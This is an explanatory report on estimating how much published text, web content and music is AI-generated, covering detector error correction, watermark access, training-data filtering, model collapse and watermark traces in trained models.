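Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 9% of a large collection of news articles. The true share of AI-generated articles is (9 − 1) / (80 − 1) = 10.1%. In every 1,000 articles, the detector misses about 20 AI-generated ones and wrongly flags about 9 human-written ones, so 9% is slightly too low.

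Suppose the writers replaced a quarter of the words before publishing, and the detection rate fell to 17%, as it did in OpenAI's test. The same 9% then gives a true share of (9 − 1) / (17 − 1) = 50%. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's detection rates.

| Editing before publication | Detection rate | True share if 9% is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None, 400-token texts | 92% | 8.8% |
| None, 200-token texts | 80% | 10.1% |
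| A tenth of the words replaced | 66% | 12.3% |
| Half the texts unedited, half with a quarter of the words replaced | 54.5% | 15.0% |
| A quarter of the words replaced | 17% | 50.0% |

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. With 10,000 articles, the margin of sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points if the detection rate is 80%, and 3.5 points if it is 17%. Testing a million articles would make both margins negligible, but the researcher still couldn't tell whether the answer was 10% or 50% without knowing how much the AI-generated text had been edited.

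The researcher can calculate a minimum because no detection rate exceeds 100%. The true share is at least (9 − 1) / (100 − 1) = 8.1%, however much people edited. There is no useful maximum, because a detection rate of 9% would mean that every article came from AI.

The false positive rate matters more when AI content is rare. If a detector catches 80% of AI-generated articles and flags 1.5% of all articles, the true AI-generated share is 0.6% with a false positive rate of 1%, but 1.3% with a rate of 0.5%. Watermarks have an advantage because their false positive rate follows from the mathematics of the key. Zhao and colleagues point out that forensic detectors have no such guarantee and that their reported false positive rates are seldom below 1 in 1,000.

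### Newspapers and the web

The main studies of 2025 and 2026 used forensic detectors or tracked changes in vocabulary, and neither method requires an AI company's permission. Researchers can measure false positives by testing texts published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because hardly anyone used AI to write before then.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing. The flagged share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

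To check for false positives, the team also tested 5,029 opinion articles published in three national newspapers before ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged five, a false positive rate of 0.10%, so false positives probably explain very little of the 9.1%. Missed AI articles are harder to rule out. The corrected share would be 10.0% if Pangram caught 90% of the AI articles, and 15.0% if editing reduced the detection rate to 60%.

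Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had rated as human and 500 that it had rated as AI-generated. GPTZero's ratings matched Pangram's for 98.4% of the first group and 78.4% of the second. This doesn't establish that Pangram's ratings are correct, because both detectors could miss the same heavily edited articles. Some members of the team work for Pangram Labs, which benefits if its product looks accurate. The team published links to the articles, so others can repeat the test with a different detector.

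Visokay and colleagues corrected for both kinds of error. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, in 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They tested every page with Open Pangram, a version of the detector that anyone can download, and the English pages with a second detector, Binoculars. They estimated false positive rates from pages from before 2022, separately by language, length and type of site. They estimated detection rates from four collections of texts of known origin. Their statistical model included the uncertainty about these rates in the final result.

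They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. They criticise the Pew Research Center for reporting only the share of English pages that one detector flagged, because that figure includes all of the detector's errors.

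Some false positives probably remain after the correction. For 2019, the model gives shares between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how well connected a site is, although language models can't have written many web pages by then. The rise of 21.7 percentage points since December 2021 is therefore probably more reliable than the level of 24%. The detection rates are also uncertain, because test texts may have been edited less than those on real websites.

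The two studies also show why an estimate for one collection may not apply to another. In the newspapers, Pangram flagged 31.0% of non-English articles and 8.0% of English ones. On the web, the corrected shares were 17.0% for pages without English and 32.8% for English-only pages. Most of the non-English newspaper articles came from Spanish-language outlets in the United States, which may rely on machine translation more than the average foreign website does.

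### Marker words in biomedical papers

Researchers can also estimate AI use without a detector, by tracking words that became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) used 379 such words, including "delves", "potential" and "these", to study 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. It extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to estimate how often people would have used the word without AI.

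In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with the 33% predicted from the earlier trend. The word works like a crude detector, so the correction formula applies here too. The word's false positive rate is 33%, and its detection rate is the unknown share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33) = 25% of abstracts had help from AI.

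Holzwarth and colleagues then checked whether papers contained any word from a group. If the group is large enough, almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of its words, so the detection rate approaches 100% and the minimum estimate comes close to the true share. The researchers found signs of AI assistance in 89% of papers from December 2025. A paper counts even if AI helped with only one section, so this figure isn't comparable with the 9% for newspapers. Among 255-word excerpts, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

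The team tested the method on simulated papers and recovered the true AI-assisted share to within 2 percentage points, but the simulation assumed that human word use stayed the same, which is the method's weakest point. The team compared countries using a group of marker words, at least one of which appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. If the human rate had stayed at 83%, the AI-assisted share would be at least 12 / 17 = 71%. If people had picked up the words from reading AI text and the human rate had risen to 90%, the minimum would be 5 / 10 = 50%.

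*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) therefore describes such results as a "conditional lower bound", which holds only if writing produced without AI did not also change. Holzwarth and colleagues think changes in human vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing. They also point to a mid-2025 survey in which more than 70% of respondents said they used AI to help them write. The survey supports a high figure, but not 89% specifically.

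Other researchers have tried to measure the detection rate by having AI models write sample texts and counting the marker words in them. Two such studies examined the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, and their estimates were 35% and 18%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of models and prompts.

### AI music on Deezer

A platform can test everything its users upload, including items that few people ever see. The music streaming service Deezer has done so since January 2025 with its own forensic detector. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that by October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Deezer had detected over 42 million such tracks by the end of August.

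These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, so the AI share of Deezer's music depends heavily on whether it is measured by uploads or by streams. Deezer keeps detected tracks out of its recommendations, which affects their share of streams. Up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which suggests that AI tracks made up an even smaller share of what people listened to.

The detector looks for inaudible traces that differ between music generators, so it can identify which generator made a track. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Correcting for these errors would raise a flagged share of 50% to only 50.1%.

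But neither announcement describes the tracks used to measure these error rates, and the detector is aimed at the most prolific generators, such as Suno and Udio. If a quarter of AI tracks came from generators that it missed entirely, and it flagged 50% of uploads, then two-thirds of uploads would be AI-generated. Deezer also keeps improving the detector, so part of the reported growth may come from better detection.

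Other organisations can license the detector, and the music magazine Billboard uses it for its charts. But they can't fully repeat Deezer's measurements, because Deezer announced in July that it would delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had streamed for six months.

### What the providers' keys would add

Russell, Visokay, Holzwarth and their colleagues did not have the providers' keys, so they could not establish which companies' systems people had used or confirm their results with a watermark. Deezer can identify the generator from the traces it leaves, but it can't check its count against the generators' own records or marks.

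Watermark keys would have been of limited help in these studies. ChatGPT's and Claude's text carried no watermark in 2025, so of the three main providers, only Google could have used a key to identify its text in the newspapers or the biomedical papers. Russell and colleagues also couldn't have used a key to determine what AI contributed to the "mixed" articles, because a watermark doesn't distinguish AI writing from AI editing.

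For text published since the autumn of 2026, keys are more useful, but a researcher also needs to know how much of a provider's output is watermarked. If 2% of articles carry OpenAI's watermark and OpenAI marks half of its text, about 4% came from OpenAI's models. If it marks a fifth, the share is 10%. Rijo reports that OpenAI's documents don't specify which ChatGPT output is eligible for the watermark. Anthropic makes the calculation easier by marking text worldwide and publishing a list of the models that do so.

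Watermarks could also improve the estimates from forensic detectors. A researcher could collect published articles that carry Claude's watermark and count how many Pangram flags. This would measure Pangram's detection rate on real articles instead of test samples. The rate would probably be somewhat too high, because heavily edited articles lose their watermark and would be missing from the sample.

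### What each arrangement permits

| Research task | Private detection | Restricted detection | Public detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a large collection | Only the provider can do it | Possible if the approval covers bulk queries | Possible through software, but impractical by hand |
| Testing texts that must not leave an archive | Only if the provider works inside the archive | Not with an ordinary hosted detector | Possible if researchers run the detector themselves |
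| Repeating a study | Only the provider can do it | Other approved researchers can | Anyone can, with the same version if they kept a copy |
| Comparing providers | Every provider has to take part | Every provider has to approve the researcher | Researchers can test all detectors on the same texts |
| Publishing results a provider dislikes | The provider decides | Researchers may fear losing access | No permission needed |

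Public access to detectors is of little use for this work if people have to enter each item by hand. At one a minute, the newspaper study's 186,507 articles would take a full-time researcher about 78 weeks. For images and audio, OpenAI's checker is more suitable than Google's, which bans bulk queries. For text, the table's public column is still hypothetical for the main providers' watermarks. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes Aaronson as "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. However, the EU's Code gives approved researchers unlimited queries to signatories' detectors.

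Unlimited queries don't help with collections that researchers aren't allowed to upload. A journal that wants to know how many of its peer reviews were AI-generated would have to send confidential reviews to an AI company, and a newspaper archive's licence may forbid sharing the articles. Visokay and colleagues avoided this problem by running Open Pangram on their own computers. A provider that won't publish its watermark key could use a protocol like VOW, which hides the text from the provider, but the archive would then learn which words the watermark favours.

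Comparing providers requires knowing each detector's detection rate on the same kind of text. Suppose one company's detector flags 4% of a collection and another's flags 2%, both with a false positive rate of 1%. If the first detector catches 80% of marked texts and the second only 30%, the true shares are 3.8% and 3.4%, although the flagged shares make the first company's system seem twice as popular. A company with a weak watermark would benefit from a ranking by flagged share, and it could prevent a more accurate ranking by refusing the access needed to measure its detection rate.

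### When the detector changes during a study

An update to a hosted detector can change the measured share of AI-generated content even when the true share stays the same. Suppose 10% of new articles in a collection carry a mark all year. In January the detector catches 60% of them, with a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 6.9% of all the articles. In June the provider raises the detection rate to 80% and the false positive rate stays the same, so the detector flags 8.9%. A researcher who doesn't know about the update would report that AI use had grown by almost a third.

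Researchers can check whether a detector has changed by testing it on the same reference texts every month. With 1,000 watermarked texts, the standard error of the detection rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so a jump from 60% to 80% would be unmistakable. They also need newly generated samples to tell whether the provider has weakened the watermark in its latest models. If the detector has changed, they can run earlier articles through the new version, provided they kept the texts.

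Commercial forensic detectors have the same problem. Russell and colleagues used version 2.0 of Pangram, but the result pages they link to now show version 3.2. They report that the labels were consistent. Researchers can keep the exact version of a downloaded detector, such as Open Pangram, and rerun it years later.

### Who gets to do the research

A provider that restricts access can influence the evidence without interfering in any study. It could approve researchers who want to measure how well watermarks survive editing and turn down those who want to count AI-written spam. Every published result might be correct, but readers wouldn't know which studies the provider had prevented. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic selects researchers this way, but outsiders can't rule it out unless the companies publish their refusals and the reasons for them.

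Approved researchers may also hold back findings that embarrass the provider. A team that needs one company's detector for a three-year project has a reason not to publish an embarrassing figure in the first year. Fixed access periods would reduce this pressure, as would a rule that the provider may correct technical errors but not delay publication. An independent body could decide on applications so that the provider no longer chooses who scrutinizes it, though that body would still need the provider to keep the detector running.

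Forensic detection can still involve conflicts of interest, since Pangram Labs sells the detector used in the newspaper study and Deezer sells its own. But a sceptical researcher can test the same newspaper articles with a competitor's detector. That isn't possible with OpenAI's watermark, because only OpenAI can offer a detector for it.

### Could providers publish the figures themselves?

A provider might reply that outsiders don't need access because it can measure the share itself and publish the result. This argument has some merit, since the provider knows which models mark their output and how strongly, can run its detector on millions of pages at little expense, and doesn't have to reveal anything that helps forgers. Only the provider has the data to answer some questions, such as how much text its system produces in total.

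But a bare figure would be nearly worthless. A provider that announced that its detector had flagged 9% of news articles, with a false positive rate of 1%, would leave readers with a true share anywhere from 8.1% upwards. The provider may also prefer not to publish a high figure for spam or student essays. To make its statistics checkable, it would have to disclose:

- how it chose the texts, with a list of links or hashes so that others can find the same ones
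- the number of texts tested and flagged, not just the final estimate
- the detector's version and threshold, and any changes during the study
- the detection and false positive rates for each kind of text, language and degree of editing, with the samples behind them
- the share of its output that carried the mark during the period

It should also announce the plan and the publication date in advance, so that it can't quietly drop an unwelcome result.

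Outsiders could then check a random sample of the provider's results. The provider would first publish its result for every text, and an independent researcher would randomly pick 1,000 texts for an approved institution to test again. If the provider had misreported even 1 result in 200, the sample would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one misreported result. A provider that didn't want to share the detector with anyone could instead supply zero-knowledge proofs for the 1,000 texts. With PVMark and SynthID-Text, this would take one server about two days if each text had 2,000 tokens.

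## Filtering AI output from training data

Data curators choose the documents on which AI models train. They may want to recognise AI text partly because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, models trained on their own output may get worse. Curators have to keep, label or remove each document, so they can't correct for a detector's errors in the total, as someone estimating the share of AI text can.

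Licensing is another reason to filter AI output. A provider may forbid its customers to train competing models on its output. To respect such terms, a curator has to know which company's system wrote a text, and most forensic detectors can't determine that. The provider's watermark detector could, but if detection is private, the curator can't use it.

Curators also have to keep test questions out of the training data, because a model trained on the answers looks more capable than it is. *FLUX* (2026) describes a training corpus whose developers compared 62 million documents with nine sets of test questions and removed the 243 that contained the same or nearly the same wording. This comparison requires no AI detector, but it could miss an AI-written page that rewords a question. A detector could help curators decide which pages to examine more closely.

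### Model collapse

A model trained on another model's output can fail to learn things the first model rarely wrote. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 human documents, and a model reproduces it equally often. If a second model trains on 1,000 of the first model's documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case no later model in the chain can learn it. Researchers named this kind of decline model collapse in 2023. It became widely known in 2024, when *Nature* published a study by Shumailov and colleagues suggesting that training on AI output would severely damage future models.

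*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from the 2023 version of the work by Shumailov's team. The team trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then continued the training over successive generations with the models' own output. The models' error on real text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's. Later models also produced text that the first would never have produced.

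The harm from training on AI text depends on whether it replaces human text or is added to it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases by training language models on children's stories. The models had at most 125 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. In one series, each model trained only on its predecessor's stories, and error rose with each generation. In the other, each model trained on the original stories plus those written by all earlier models, and error stayed level or fell. The original stories stood in for human text but were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With pictures of faces, keeping the original data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

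For simple linear models, the difference can be calculated. Every generation introduces a new random error of about the same size. If new data replace the old, the squared errors add up, so after ten generations the total is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total. Its error therefore shifts the model by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² to the squared error. After ten generations, the total is

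1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

times that of the first. It never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to other statistical models.

The more pessimistic *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, also for simplified models, that mixing in human data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the share of AI data shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1% AI data can be enough to stop a model from improving further. The pessimistic result and Gerstgrasser's can both be true because they rest on different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser's team meant error that keeps growing from one generation to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* means that extra data no longer brings the usual improvement.

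Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 publications. They conclude that the most dramatic forecasts depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers will throw away their human data, but that the loss of rare information is a real danger. Schaeffer also worked on Gerstgrasser's study, so the two papers are not independent.

The disagreement continued in 2026. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of AI data can cause collapse and stresses the need to keep enough human data. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala (2026) found no loss of accuracy from AI text in a small fine-tuning experiment. The experiment did show a risk from filtering too aggressively, once the filter removed more documents than AI had written.

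Developers also train on AI text on purpose. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model solve mathematics problems and kept only solutions that passed several checks, including one for a correct answer. A small model scored 64.5% on a school mathematics test before training on 2,400 of these solutions and 75.5% afterwards. *Context Collapse* describes similar methods, in which a checker accepts or rejects each generated passage before it enters the training data.

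A curator may prefer to label AI text instead of deleting it. The curator can then limit the share of AI text, check its quality, or exclude it from tests meant to use human writing. Labelling also makes false positives less harmful, because a human document wrongly labelled as AI can stay in the corpus.

### A corpus of one billion documents

Suppose a corpus contains 900 million human documents and 100 million marked AI documents from three providers, with 40 million of the AI documents coming from the largest provider. Each provider's detector finds 80% of the documents with that provider's mark and wrongly flags 1% of all others, and the detectors err independently.

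If the largest provider can detect only its own mark, it removes 32 million AI documents and leaves 68 million. A curator with all three detectors removes 80 million, but together the detectors also flag about 27 million human documents (1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%).

| Detectors available | AI documents removed | AI documents left | Human documents discarded | AI share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
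| None | 0 | 100 million | 0 | 10% |
| The largest provider's | 32 million | 68 million | 9 million | 7.1% |
| All three | 80 million | 20 million | 27 million | 2.2% |

(The table ignores the AI documents, at most 600,000, that only another provider's detector flags, by accident.)

A stricter threshold would avoid most of the loss of human text. In the green-list example, a threshold of 122 favoured words gave a detection rate of 83% and a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Three such detectors would remove 83 million AI documents and only 2.7 million human ones.

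Editing is a bigger problem. If people replaced a quarter of the words in every AI document and the detection rate fell to 17%, as it did in OpenAI's test, the three original detectors would remove 17 million AI documents and 27 million human ones.

A watermark detector's mistakes should be spread fairly evenly across human writing, because the watermark key doesn't depend on a document's subject or style. A forensic detector may wrongly flag some kinds of writing more often, and a filter based on it would make those kinds rarer in the training data. Myakala therefore measured false positives separately for legal texts, clinical texts and computer code, which are naturally repetitive.

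For AI documents without a mark, a curator needs a forensic detector or can keep only text from before ChatGPT's release.

### Running a detector in bulk

At 100 queries a second, a hosted detector would take 116 days to check the corpus's one billion documents, and three detectors used one after another would take almost a year. The calculation itself is fast. Sander and colleagues measured 0.007 milliseconds per token for the basic version of TextSeal's detector. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, one machine would need 81 days and 100 machines less than a day. Curators therefore need either a detector they can run themselves or a bulk arrangement with the provider.

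The provider could scan a copy of the corpus in bulk and return a list of flagged documents. Many curators start from Common Crawl's archive of the web, so a provider could scan it once and share the list with all of them. The list would show only whether each page was flagged, and the pages are already online. A curator with licensed or unpublished documents would have to show them to a possible competitor to have them scanned.

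Curators who want to run a detector themselves need a key, such as the public one in the two-key design of Milis and colleagues. The TextSeal2 design by Sander and colleagues would allow a separate key for each curator, but adding keys would increase the amount of text each curator needs. With ten keys, a curator would need roughly ten times as much text as the provider to reach the same certainty.

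### Unequal access among curators

Private detection favours developers whose own systems produce much of the AI text online. In the example, the largest provider can reduce the AI share from 10% to 7.1% with its own key. A university or an open-data project without its own AI system can't use watermarks to filter out any AI text.

Restricted detection narrows this gap only for some curators. The list of organisations eligible for Anthropic's detector doesn't mention people who compile training data. A university team could apply as researchers, but a volunteer project or a small company that publishes open datasets might not qualify. The EU's Code gives approved researchers unlimited queries, but the service may still be too slow for a billion documents.

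It is less clear whether the advantage matters. If the findings of Gerstgrasser and colleagues carry over to commercial models, a corpus with 10% AI text does little harm as long as the human text stays in. If even 0.1% AI text stops a model from improving, the largest provider's filter and a filter with all three detectors are both far too weak. Filtering would help most if the harm grew steadily with the share of AI text. Small experiments and simplified mathematics can't settle whether that happens in a commercial model.

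Curators without keys can also use forensic detectors. A forensic detector with the same error rates would detect all three providers' text in a single test, so it would remove 80 million AI documents and only 9 million human ones. Open Pangram, the detector used for the web estimates, would also work on a private corpus.

The provider's advantage may still be larger than these figures suggest. In the main collapse experiments, models were trained on their predecessors' output, so a developer's own output may harm its next model most, and that is the text its detector finds. Researchers could test this by training identical models on two versions of a corpus, one filtered with the provider's key and one with a forensic detector. The collapse studies described above didn't make this comparison.

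The advantage of private detection is easier to establish for licensing. A provider with access to its competitors' training data can check whether the data contain its output, while the competitors can't check this themselves before training.

### Traces of a watermark in a trained model

A watermark can also leave traces in a model trained on marked text. In the green-list design, a given key always favours the same words after the same preceding words. If a phrase appears often in the marked training texts, the model learns which words tend to follow it, including the slight excess of favoured ones. The model then picks the favoured words slightly more often in its own output, even though it has no key.

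*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that developers can deliberately train a model to produce a watermark, although the watermark fades after further training on normal text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that watermarked text leaves detectable traces in a model trained on it, even if the person training the model doesn't intend it. They call such text "radioactive".

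In one experiment, researchers used Meta's Llama 2 to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without a green-list watermark that favoured a quarter of the vocabulary. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama 1, on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the text was watermarked.

The traces are too weak to see in a single answer, so the test needs far more text than ordinary detection. If the testers have the suspect model's weights, they feed it marked text and record its most likely next word at each position. They use the key to count how many of these predictions are favoured words. For a model that never trained on marked text, the share should be about 25%. Sander's team scored 225,000 predictions, for which the expected count is 56,250, with a standard deviation of 205. A rise to 25.5% would add 1,125 favoured words, or 5.5 standard deviations,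 whereas in a 200-word answer it would add only one word.

If the testers can only query the model, they score its answers instead, which takes about 10,000 queries. The test also works better if the provider has kept the marked texts it generated for the suspect. Each p-value in the table is the probability that a model without marked training data would score at least as high as the tested model.

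| Text available for the test | With only the model's answers | With the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| The marked texts used in training | Below 10⁻¹⁰ if 1% of the training text was marked | Below 10⁻³⁰ if 1% was marked |
| Only other text with the same mark | Below 10⁻⁵ if 10% was marked | Below 10⁻⁵ if 5% was marked |

These percentages are for fine-tuning on a small dataset. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that the trace also depends on the size of the model, the training method and the amount of other text in the training data. A few marked pages among trillions of tokens would therefore be much harder to detect than 5% of a fine-tuning set.

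Detection also depends on how many preceding tokens the watermark combines with its key. Sander and colleagues found a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and about 0.04 with four. Longer sequences of words repeat less often in the training data, so a longer context makes the watermark's traces harder to find, though it also makes the watermark harder to forge. Further training on human text weakened the traces but didn't remove them, raising the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ in a test with 10% marked data.

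The 2026 TextSeal study extended the finding to other watermarks and to mathematical reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote solutions marked with Aaronson's scheme, TextSeal or SynthID-Text, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,000 of them. All three watermarks carried over to the smaller model. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 10⁻¹¹⁰ with a detector that gives more weight to positions where several next tokens were plausible. This matters for deployed systems because Claude and Gemini use versions of SynthID-Text. But Sander and colleagues had the smaller model's weights and the exact training texts, which a company investigating a competitor usually lacks.

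### Claims that a competitor copied a model

Training one model to imitate another's output is called distillation. A provider that suspects a competitor of distilling its model without permission could test the competitor's model for traces of its watermark and use the result as evidence. The test requires the key that identifies which words the watermark favours, so if the provider keeps the key private, only the accuser can produce this evidence.

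A small mistake in the test can produce overwhelming evidence against an innocent company. The test questions may contain marked text, and a model that merely repeats phrases from them will appear to favour the key's words. When Sander and colleagues didn't correct for this, a model with no marked training data had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the test based on its answers. When they counted each combination of words only once and ignored combinations that appeared in the question, the average p-value rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

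*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another source of false alarms. Because of selection bias, a model that was not trained on the watermarked text can still predict the watermark's favoured words more often than chance if its language resembles that of the model that wrote the text. Many AI models train on similar data, so this could easily affect a comparison between two competitors' models.

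An outsider who had the key could look for such errors by running the same test on several models that are certainly innocent, such as those finished before the provider began marking its output. With private detection, the accused company can't do this, nor can it find out whether the provider tested 50 competitors and announced only the most suspicious result. Restricted access to an ordinary detector helps little, because Sander's team found that simply running one on the model's answers doesn't reliably reveal the traces.

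Even a correct result doesn't show how the marked text got into the training data. The competitor may have sent millions of questions to the provider's system, or it may have collected web pages that the provider's customers had published. The 2024 study mentions a third possibility, that workers paid to write training examples had used ChatGPT. To prove unauthorised copying, the provider would also need evidence such as account records or payments.

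A court could have the test checked by giving the key to an independent expert, who would repeat the test on the suspected model and on models not trained on the provider's output. Or the provider could keep the key and use a system like PVMark to prove the count of favoured words. The system would first have to be adapted to test a model's predictions instead of finished text. At the speed measured for the green-list watermark, proofs for 225,000 words would take about an hour.

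*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* proposes that people who publish test questions mark them with their own key before release. They can then check whether a model was trained on the questions without depending on an AI company. If a developer disputes the result, they can disclose the key and let anyone repeat the test. An AI provider would lose more by disclosing its key, because that key also protects all its previously marked text against forgery.
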